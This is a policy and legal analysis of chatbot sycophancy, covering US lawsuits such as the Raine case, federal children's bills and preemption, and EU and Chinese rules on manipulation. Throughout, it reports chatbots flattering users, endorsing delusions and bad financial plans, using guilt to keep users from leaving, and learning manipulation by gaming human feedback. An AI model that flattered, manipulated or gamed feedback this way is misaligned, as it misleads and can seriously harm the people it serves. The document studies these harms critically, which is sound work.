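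California courts allow this test only when jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that language models are too technical for that, although many jurors will have used one by now. The test also protects users less as sycophancy becomes better known, because people come to expect less safety. But knowing about sycophancy in general doesn't help someone spot it in a particular reply. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that users can't tell an honest error from an answer that accommodates them.

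Under the risk-benefit test (elsewhere usually called risk-utility), jurors weigh a design's dangers against its benefits. They consider how likely and serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been. OpenAI could point to the many users who value a warm chatbot and to the risk of making a model discouraging or preachy.

California's version of this test favours plaintiffs because once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states follow the rule in the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. Under that rule, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and the plaintiff generally has to identify that alternative (*Operational Agency*, 2026).

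### What would count as a safer design?

OpenAI can't find and remove a sycophantic part of a model the way a carmaker can move a badly placed fuel tank, because the tendency is spread across billions of numerical settings. In discussing design-defect law, the National Law Review similarly notes that developers often can't trace a model's output to specific code.

Plaintiffs can avoid this problem by treating the training process as the design. A company chooses its reward signals, its instructions to raters and the tests a model must pass before launch, and its internal documents should record those choices. It then matters less that nobody can say which settings produced a given reply.

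They would still have to describe something safer, and there are at least four candidates:

- **An earlier version.** The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was plainly feasible. This helps only people whom the withdrawn update harmed in the few days it was available.
- **A rival's model.** *Operational Agency* discusses a robotaxi company, Cruise, whose car tried to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed put. Because Waymo and Mobileye had documented that their cars would stop safely, the paper infers that a better design was feasible. A plaintiff could similarly cite Claude, but Anthropic's largest reported improvements came in late 2025, after most of the injuries in these cases.
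- **Different instructions.** For *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), researchers built a more and a less sycophantic chatbot that differed only in their system instructions. But the researchers had supplied the solutions to the tasks, and a separate model worked out what the user had misunderstood. No chatbot has an answer key to a user's marriage or state of mind.
- **Controls around the model.** *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) proposes built-in friction, modes in which the chatbot challenges the user, and limits on use. These are the easiest to explain to a jury, but they mostly leave the tendency to agree in place.

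In California, plaintiffs in strict-liability cases can also cite improvements that a company made after the injury, which they generally can't do to prove negligence. Models have become less sycophantic so quickly that OpenAI's later products may be the plaintiffs' best evidence, though they would still have to show that the improvement was feasible earlier.

Every model sometimes agrees when it shouldn't, so the comparison has to be between rates. If a chatbot endorses a user's delusion in a fraction p of its replies, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one endorsement in n replies is

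1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, using invented figures, that each reply has a 3% chance of endorsing the user's delusion in the version the user had, and a 0.6% chance in a safer version. Over 10 replies, the chance of at least one endorsement is 26% with the first version and 6% with the second. Over 200 replies, it is 99.8% and 70%. The company could then argue that even the safer version would probably have endorsed the delusion. The plaintiff could answer that the user would have received about one endorsement instead of six, and that the repetition caused the harm. To decide between these arguments, a jury would need tests of long conversations, which are much rarer than tests of single replies.

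### Causation and misuse

OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. In a filing quoted in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, the company says that a full reading of his chats shows this. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the think tank AEI, reports that OpenAI also says ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer his questions about self-harm and directed him to help more than 100 times.

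The referrals are relevant but not decisive. If ChatGPT gave Adam a hotline number in one reply and validated his hopelessness in the next, jurors would have to decide what effect the two replies had together. A company could follow the kind of crisis protocol most state laws require and still lose a design-defect case.

Causation is unusually hard to prove for sycophancy because the user's belief comes first. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion didn't necessarily start it. Knox and colleagues explain that courts have mostly rejected similar claims against makers of video games and fast food, partly because the companies blamed the plaintiffs' existing tendencies.

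In a July 2026 lawsuit, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had already shared with it (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). His illness isn't a complete defence, since defendants are generally liable for injuring vulnerable people too, but he will have to show that ChatGPT made his condition worse.

These plaintiffs have better evidence than most plaintiffs do, because chat logs record when a belief appeared and how the chatbot answered. Experts could also send the same messages to a safer model and compare the replies. This works only until the replies first differ in an important way, since a user who got a different answer would have written something else next.

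According to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI also says that Adam misused ChatGPT, and it relies on terms that limit its liability. Misuse usually excuses a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable. OpenAI has good reason to expect people in distress to confide in ChatGPT, given its own estimates of how many users show signs of mental illness. Neither argument works well against the estate of Soelberg's mother in the parallel state case over her death, because she wasn't the one using ChatGPT.

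Developers have a stronger case that the harm was unforeseeable when a user attacks other people. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars developers from using the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

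### Could these lawsuits change the model for everyone?

Product-liability law protects adults as well as minors, unlike New York's and California's flattery rules. If a jury found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT defectively, improving the teenage tier would not address the claims of Madden, Brooks or Irwin, and the company would have to change something adults use.

So far, companies have responded to lawsuits mainly by separating minors from adults, as Character.AI and OpenAI did. That is a natural response to cases about teenagers, so cases involving adults matter most to anyone who wants a general rule.

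Lawsuits also usually come after someone has been hurt. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports one exception, a San Francisco judge's order in April 2026 that OpenAI keep an alleged stalker's account locked. But that order covered one account and left the model unchanged. A statute, by contrast, can require a company to test for sycophancy before release.

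The cases that reach court are also unusually extreme. Frances and Pierre (2026) count at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, involving six adults and four minors. Seven of these ten people had died by suicide. Tort law, the law of civil injuries, offers much less to people who lose only money or suffer only emotionally. The woman who loses her savings on ice cream in cardboard boxes would have little chance of winning a suit, just as gamblers seldom win suits against casinos.

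This selection affects what companies have reason to fix. OpenAI could reduce its legal risk by detecting delusions and suicidal thoughts more reliably and handling those conversations differently. That might save lives, but the chatbot could remain sycophantic with everyone else. Training it to be less sycophantic would help more people, but a company will probably do that only if the targeted fix is inadequate or the change in training is cheap.

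Settlements further weaken the effect on other companies. Lawyers can still cite Conway's ruling, but no appeals court reviewed it, so it set no binding precedent. Chambers notes that the burden of handing over evidence can push companies to settle even when they might win. For the first eight San Francisco cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. OpenAI therefore has good reason to settle the strongest cases against it before a verdict, and outsiders may never learn whether it promised to change its training.

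A children's statute could still influence these cases. Four of the first eight plaintiffs allege that OpenAI was negligent because it violated California's criminal law against encouraging suicide. A child might be able to use a violation of SB 1119's flattery rule the same way, though an adult probably couldn't, because legislators did not write that rule to protect adults.

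## Could federal law widen, narrow or close this route?

Congress has not passed a chatbot law, so the rules still come from the states and from lawsuits. A federal law could extend limits on manipulation to children in every state, or it could bar minors from companion chatbots. It could also override state law (preemption) and stop states from writing general rules. The current bills lapse when a new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, but sponsors often reintroduce the same text.

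### An age ban

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and 19 other senators of both parties, is the strictest of the leading bills. It would bar anyone under 18 from using an AI companion. The original text would have made everyone prove their age before using any chatbot, but the version the Judiciary Committee reported on May 11, 2026 requires this only for companions. The Record notes that the committee vote was unanimous, and that civil-liberties groups thought the wording could keep children from using chatbots for homework.

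Under the revised text, a companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction. It must also show lasting affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or play a persistent character that presents itself as sentient, fictional or social. Character.AI clearly qualifies. ChatGPT is harder to classify because the same person may ask it about tax and confide in it about a divorce.

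An operator would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult, and repeat the check periodically. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The federal attorney general could seek up to $250,000 per violation. The bill would also create crimes, with fines of up to the same amount, for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill themselves.

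The bill's findings state that companions "can manipulate emotions", but none of its duties limits manipulation, and the text never mentions sycophancy or flattery. The attorney general couldn't fill this gap by regulation, because the bill forbids regulations that impose requirements it doesn't expressly authorise. At the start of each conversation, adults would get a notice that the chatbot is AI. They would also get regular reminders that it doesn't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

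### Parental controls and safeguards

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), led by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, would require a family account for children under 13 and a parent's consent for teenagers. The bill covers general assistants but exempts business and educational tools. It requires no age checks, so its duties would apply only if the operator knows a user is a minor or the circumstances make that clear.

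Parents with a family account could limit the child's time, read every conversation, and decide how long the chatbot may retain what the child has told it. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to this approach on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The default memory setting would have to be the most protective one. Like New York's limit on memory, this default might reduce sycophancy more than anything else in the bill.

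The CHATBOT Act's only mention of sycophancy is a requirement that the National Science Foundation study how common "sycophantic or excessively affirming behavior" is and how it affects minors. As introduced, the bill gives the foundation two years to do the study but only one year to report the findings. The Senate Commerce Committee sent the bill to the Senate floor in August, in a version that also requires reasonable efforts against obscene content and against materially assisting suicide, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

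The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff, is the federal bill closest to California's SB 1119. An operator would have to treat every user as a child until it verified that they were an adult, by estimating their age or accepting an age signal from their device or app store. If two signals conflicted, the younger age would count. The operator would also have to assess risks to children before launch, before releasing a materially different version, and every year, and reasonably mitigate any it found.

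According to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), the SAFE KIDS Act would prohibit emotional manipulation or dependence. The bill lists many of the outputs that California restricts, such as discouraging breaks, encouraging secrecy from parents, and asking for purchases to keep a relationship going, but it does not list flattery. It presents these outputs as examples of "any output that would reasonably lead a child" to think the chatbot is human, so an operator could argue that a chatbot may ask a child to keep secrets as long as it is obviously software. The sponsors could fix this by putting the prohibition on manipulation and the prohibition on seeming human in separate clauses.

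The House is further along than the Senate, but its legislation would require less of chatbot operators. It passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills, by 267–117 on June 29. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the Act's chatbot duties would apply if the operator knew or should have known that the user was a minor. The operator would then have to disclose that the chatbot is AI, offer crisis resources in response to prompts about suicide, and adopt reasonable policies on harms such as sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs.

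| Bill | Age checks | Enforcement | Manipulation and sycophancy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Proof of adulthood for every companion user | Up to $250,000 per violation | Mentions manipulation in its findings only | Out of committee; no Senate vote |
| CHATBOT Act | None required | FTC penalties and state lawsuits | Orders a study of sycophancy | Out of committee; no Senate vote |
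| SAFE KIDS Act | Age estimation or a device signal | FTC oversight and independent audits | Restricts several manipulative outputs | Apparently still in committee |
| KIDS Act (chatbot duties) | None specified; "should have known" standard | FTC penalties and state lawsuits | No main duty on either | Passed the House; no Senate vote |

The CHATBOT Act and the KIDS Act would let the FTC seek penalties for a first violation, which it usually can't do now. Senators have introduced other children's bills. One from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

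### What each design would do to the adult model

Banning minors gives a company little reason to make its companion chatbot less manipulative, because all its remaining users are adults and the law only requires it to give them notices. A ban also removes the teenagers, parents and children's advocates who might have noticed faults in the product and complained.

The GUARD Act could still affect adults through its definition of a companion. Suppose a general assistant earns $10 a year from each adult and 4% of adults would leave rather than prove their age (both figures are invented). If the assistant counted as a companion, age checks would cost its operator about 40 cents a year per adult in lost revenue. The operator would do better to train its model not to show affection to any user, if that lost it less than 40 cents per adult. This incentive is much stronger than in the earlier example,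 where a large company might save 5 cents per adult by not building a teenage tier.

However, the change would remove affection but not false agreement, since a chatbot can confirm a wrong date without any warmth. The operator could also move its affectionate features into a separate app that requires proof of age, where verified adults would get a companion with no limits on flattery.

A duty to assess and reduce risk can affect how a model is trained, because the operator has to look for the source of a problem. The SAFE KIDS Act would require a company releasing a materially different version of its chatbot to consider foreseeable harm from the design, along with evidence from real use. That would make it harder to justify launching without testing for sycophancy, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

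The harms that count are physical harm, financial harm, severe psychological harm, and harm related to privacy or discrimination. A chatbot that encourages a girl to leave school and trade shares for a living might create a foreseeable risk of financial harm, but one that overpraises her essay would not. The operator could also meet its duty with a separate tier for teenagers. The safeguards approach therefore allows for a better model shared by teenagers and adults, but does not require one.

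The wording of a federal duty also affects whether it covers how chatbots are trained. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which the Senate Commerce Committee advanced on August 5 along with the CHATBOT Act, would require platforms to take "reasonable care" to prevent certain harms to minors when creating any design feature. The House's weaker version, in the KIDS Act, would require reasonable policies and procedures. The Senate's wording is more likely to cover training because a reward signal is arguably part of a chatbot's design, whereas a company can have excellent written policies and still reward its model for pleasing people. But Congress developed KOSA for social media, and a court might not apply it to a standalone chatbot.

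### Federal product liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, has no age limit. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and state attorneys general sue developers under federal law over a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. If the bill passed, OpenAI could no longer defeat such a claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service.

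The bill's definition of harm includes emotional distress and highly offensive distortions of a person's behaviour, which comes close to describing manipulation. A plaintiff would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, so the bill might help the woman with the melted ice cream less than someone whose delusion a chatbot reinforced for months. The bill would let states keep or pass stronger laws. It is probably the most useful of the federal proposals for adults, but it does not appear to have reached a floor vote.

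Its sponsors have also concentrated on children. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that on November 16 they introduced a bill to stop companies from enforcing advance arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, when a minor suffers harm online. The bill would leave adults bound by these agreements, and adults' cases matter most for a general rule.

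Durbin retires in January and hoped to pass another of the pair's bills, on child sexual abuse, before then as part of the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp doesn't mention a chatbot bill in that package.

### The executive order and its exemption

Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws before President Trump turned to an executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A proposed compromise would have spared child online safety laws, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition might leave little of the exemption. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

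Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. In this one, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.

The child-safety exemption appears only in the instructions for that draft. The advisers may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety protections, data-centre infrastructure, or a state's own use of AI. The exemption does not stop the task force from suing over a children's law or bind Congress, which can pass any preemption clause it has the votes for.

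The order also singles out state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs". A rule against agreeing with users' mistakes should be safe from this objection, since it would make outputs more truthful. New York's ban on flattery is more vulnerable to it because the ban doesn't define flattery, so a cautious operator might stop its chatbot from telling a student that their essay is excellent even when it is.

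### What later proposals would spare

In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations for the federal law. They would let states keep enforcing laws of general applicability, including those that protect children and consumers. That would cover the consumer-protection cases against OpenAI, which rest on statutes that apply to every business. SB 1119 arguably isn't such a law, because it applies only to chatbots. The recommendations therefore gave children's chatbot laws less protection than the order seemed to.

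By June, the administration was negotiating to accept KOSA, federal age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas in exchange for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The House bargain may have had a similar basis. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, writes that negotiators expected White House support, "possibly in exchange for future support of preemptive AI legislation". This is the most worrying use of child-safety politics for anyone who wants general rules, because the popularity of protecting children would help pass a law that stops states from protecting adults.

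The KIDS Act contains no such clause. It preempts only state laws that conflict with it and expressly preserves stronger protections for minors and state product-liability law. Even so, 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger laws, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

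Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) quotes Senator Maria Cantwell as saying the bill's language would have prevented landmark social media cases, while Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the bill, said it was meant to let states go further. The Congressional Research Service's reading supports Pallone. But courts can find a conflict when a state law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes, so companies could still challenge stricter state laws on that ground.

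Two other drafts would preempt more state law. One, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and, for three years, stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; quotation from Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The other, a Senate draft from September, would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

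### A rule against sycophancy towards everyone

Suppose a state requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from endorsing a false belief because the user holds it, whatever the user's age. The table lists the predicted effect of each federal text on this rule.

| Federal text | What it would displace | Effect on the state's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing by itself | Stays in force unless a court blocks it |
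| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Many laws written specifically for AI | Probably displaced; general consumer law survives |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws targeting model development, for three years | Survives if it governs replies, but not if it governs training |
| KIDS Act, as the House passed it | Conflicting laws only | Survives for all ages |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Probably displaced, with a federal duty of care in return |

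Suppose Congress preempts state AI laws but copies the order's exemption for laws relating to "child safety protections". The state could argue that the exemption saves its whole rule because children are among the people the rule protects. The argument is weak because nearly every AI law protects some children, so on that reading the exemption would leave almost nothing to preempt.

A court might instead uphold the rule only for minors. This is more likely if the exemption covers state laws "to the extent that" they protect children, since a judge can then divide one law into a permitted part and a forbidden part. Because the state wrote the rule for all users, the remaining children's law would have no age checks, no definition of a minor and no default for users of unknown age, and operators could claim not to know which users were under 18.

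If the exemption depended on the law's purpose, it might not apply at all, because a rule that never mentions children, in a statute about consumers, doesn't look like a child-safety law. So an exemption worded like the order's would probably not save the rule for adults, and would save it for minors only if the court was willing to split the rule between the two groups.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block state rules on model development, such as a ban on rewarding a model for thumbs-up clicks. It would spare rules on what a released chatbot says, but those are the most open to a free-speech challenge. For three years, states would therefore have trouble writing any sycophancy rule, for children or adults, that was safe from both preemption and a free-speech challenge. Tennessee's law against training chatbots to be manipulative would also be at risk.

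### Presenting general rules as child protection

An exemption for child safety gives legislators a reason to call every AI rule child protection. They could mention children in the title, fill the findings with cases involving teenagers, and treat every user as a minor until the operator proves otherwise. New York's S9051B already does some of this for users of unknown age, though its sponsors had ordinary reasons to write it for children.

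Labeling a general rule as child protection carries risks. Legislators who defend it that way will struggle to resist an amendment that limits it to children. A judge can also look at what the law does rather than its title, and the Supreme Court held in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957) that a state may not restrict adults to reading only what is fit for children. If many states used the exemption for laws about adults, Congress could rewrite it to cover only rules that apply exclusively to minors.

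A more honest approach would be to enact the same rule in two separate sections, one for minors and one for adults. If federal law displaced the adult section, the minors' section would remain in force with its own definitions and enforcement. Legislators could also put the adult section in the state's general consumer-protection statute. Federal law could still displace it there, because a clause on chatbots is a rule about AI, but the statute's general ban on deceptive practices would be harder to displace.

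Supporters of preemption reasonably object to inconsistent state laws. Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork that is hard to comply with and still fails to protect children. Georgia and California already define a companion differently. Congress could fix this by setting one national standard on sycophancy for all ages, but none of the leading bills contains one. If Congress displaced the state laws without such a standard, the rules would be consistent, but fewer of them would protect adults.

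### The new Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Cantwell and Pallone are in line to lead the committees that handle most chatbot bills. Cantwell has said the Senate isn't interested in preempting the social media cases, so a bill that only blocks state laws is unlikely to pass.

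A general rule for adults would still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 more House votes than the Democrats hold, if every member voted. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

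The children's bills already have Republican sponsors, so the first federal chatbot law will probably be one of them. Preemption could return as a condition of Trump's signature, especially if Democrats ask for a duty of care that covers adults as well. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible.

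The states may act first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. More state laws would give companies more reason to ask Congress for a single standard, and would give Democrats more to lose by agreeing to a weak one. A federal children's law that preempts only conflicting state rules would leave states free to protect adults too. If the final deal instead includes a broad override with an exemption for child safety, states could keep their rules for minors but might have to give up the same rules for adults.

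## How do laws that protect all users from manipulation compare?

The European Union and China have general-first regimes, which first restrict manipulation of every user and may then add protections for minors. Most American states with chatbot laws have child-first regimes, which regulate how chatbots treat minors before, or instead of, regulating how they treat everyone. A general-first law already covers adults, but it may still miss the ordinary ways in which chatbots mislead people.

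Suppose a 45-year-old electrician wants to invest his €40,000 savings in a friend's restaurant. He asks a chatbot about it every few days for two months and mentions that the lease runs out in a year. Each time, the chatbot calls the plan sound. He invests, the landlord doesn't renew the lease, and he loses the money. He wasn't ill, lonely or in debt, and the chatbot never begged or threatened him.

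### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2, 2025. Under paragraph 1(a), an authority has to prove four things:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distorted behaviour:** the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
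- **Changed decision:** they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Significant harm:** this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

Harm is the easiest element to prove in the electrician's case. Under the Act's preamble, harm includes serious damage to a person's financial interests, even when it builds up over time, and he has lost all his savings.

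The technique is harder to establish, because the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate him, and nobody did. But the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it, for example by gaming human feedback, which is close to how sycophancy arises. The guidelines are less helpful on deception, because they suggest that a chatbot's accidental falsehoods may not count if the provider has properly informed users of its limitations. A company could therefore point to its standard warning that the chatbot makes mistakes.

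The hardest element to prove is probably that the chatbot changed the electrician's decision, because he liked the restaurant before he asked. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people ask about similar plans. If 300 go ahead after using a sycophantic chatbot and 240 would have done so after using a more honest one, the sycophancy changed about 60 decisions. That is only one in five of the people who went ahead, so the electrician probably would have invested anyway. However, the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so an authority could rely on the 60 without identifying them. It would need an experiment to estimate that number, and the company has the data and models to run one.

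Paragraph 1(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. The ban could protect a confused 85-year-old or someone deep in debt, but not the electrician. Under the guidelines, loneliness doesn't normally count as this kind of vulnerability because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still break paragraph 1(a).

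One of the guidelines' examples of a harmful system is a companionship app that uses human-like emotional cues to make users attached, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicide. This example is much closer to the American lawsuits than to the electrician's case. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the AI Act's drafters did not have people's relationships with chatbots in mind.

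Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have announced such a fine against a chatbot company by early December 2026. The best-known European penalty against a companion app is Italy's €5 million fine on the maker of Replika. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that this fine came under the EU's general privacy law. Part of the case was about age checks, so even a law that covers everyone can end up protecting children first.

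### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law has a lower threshold. Since 2005, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has prohibited misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers of any age, before, during and after a sale. An authority has to show that a practice is likely to distort consumers' economic choices. It doesn't have to show that anyone suffered significant harm, or prove substantial injury as the FTC must in an unfairness case.

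On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the old rules and add new ones on dark patterns, addictive design and other digital practices. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that similar wording in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, whereas Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. That would include a company that offers a chatbot.

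*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also counts continuing to use a service as a consumer's "transactional decision". An authority could therefore argue that the chatbot's constant agreement kept the electrician paying for it. It would be harder to blame the operator for the €40,000, because the operator wasn't selling the restaurant. So the act might penalise the operator over a €20 subscription but do little about the much larger loss.

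Its test of vulnerability is broader than the AI Act's, covering age, disability and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. The electrician might qualify if he had just lost his wife.

The clearest part of the proposal is a blacklist of designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, which describes a leaked draft, lists ten of them, including making it much harder to cancel than to subscribe and constantly pressing people to change a choice they have made. The second of these might cover a companion chatbot that pleads with a user who is trying to cancel. None of the ten covers agreeing with a customer's mistakes, but the Commission could later add sycophancy to the list through a technical amendment, without a new law. That would ban it for users of every age, although companies could challenge the change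 if they thought it exceeded the Commission's powers.

The leaked draft also contained provisions on chatbots that simulate personal relationships, and it would have required platforms to let users switch off addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the advocacy group European Digital Rights in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticizes the act for leaving too much to users. The criticism applies especially well to sycophancy, because people who would switch off autoplay when it annoys them may not notice that a chatbot is being too agreeable.

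*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) presents a different objection, from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that also opposed California's AB 1064. The AI Act and the old directive do already cover some of the same conduct, but neither has a specific rule on sycophancy.

Adults will have to wait for any benefit from the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Digital Services Act took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. If the Digital Fairness Act takes as long, it will apply from autumn 2029.

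### China's rules on human-like AI

China has the most direct rule against sycophancy towards adults. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in late December 2025 and took comments until January 25, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures on April 10, which took effect on July 15.

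According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, Article 8 prohibits providers from:

- "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships
- using "emotional manipulation or other means" to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' legitimate rights and interests

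Both prohibitions protect users of every age. Providers also may not design a service to replace real social interaction or control users' psychology. When a user asks to leave, the provider may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This rule would ban the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found, including those that used guilt or a cliffhanger.

The clause on unreasonable decisions fits the electrician's case better than anything in the AI Act. The chatbot didn't manipulate his emotions, but "other means" could include telling him every few days that a bad plan was sound. The clause on catering is less clear because the law firm's translation joins catering, dependency and damaged relationships with "and". A provider could argue that agreeing with users is not enough on its own to violate it.

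If the provider detects a serious danger to the user, it must also intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The law firm's examples of such danger include major property loss as well as suicidal intent. If the electrician had told a companion app that he was about to hand over his savings, the app might have had to alert his wife. The alert could have saved the money, but many adults would resent a chatbot that reported their investments to their families.

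However, the Measures cover only services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, noted that the draft might cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text is much closer to covering only companions. It expressly excludes question-and-answer services, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. If the electrician had consulted a general assistant about leases and profit margins, the ban on catering to users probably wouldn't have applied. California defines companion chatbots more broadly, but its flattery rule protects only children.

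China adds several rules for minors. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or virtual family members, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must take measures to identify minors and give them a separate mode with time limits and reminders that the chatbot isn't real. Parents can receive safety alerts, read summaries of their child's use and block particular characters. Older people also get extra protection, mainly through guidance and prominent risk warnings.

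Although these rules apply broadly, China's state news agency, Xinhua, emphasised children. Its report on the final rules, published in the Macau Post Daily as *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), described strict safeguards on content for minors. Officials evidently find it useful to present a general rule as child protection even where they don't need votes to pass it.

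The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if it endangers life or health and causes harm. But regulators can order it to shut the service down, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it. Providers must complete this assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The threat of losing the whole business probably matters far more to a provider than the fine.

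### Rules for children in Australia and Europe

Australia took a child-first approach. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes in September 2025 that have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. The codes require companies to keep sexual material and content that encourages self-harm or disordered eating away from minors, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. They wouldn't help the electrician, or his 15-year-old daughter if a chatbot agreed with her bad plan, so they have much the same gap as most American state laws.

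In October 2026 the Australian government went further and proposed banning chatbots that seek to create "emotional intimacy", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. Critics called the plan an "Orwellian" system of censorship. A ban on intimacy would address affection more than accuracy, since a chatbot can praise a restaurant plan without sounding like a friend.

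The EU also has a proposal for children, the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission published on September 17, 2026. It is unrelated to the American bill of the same name. Roeingh explains that Article 14 would bar companions and general chatbots that minors can access from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, chatbots also couldn't reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.

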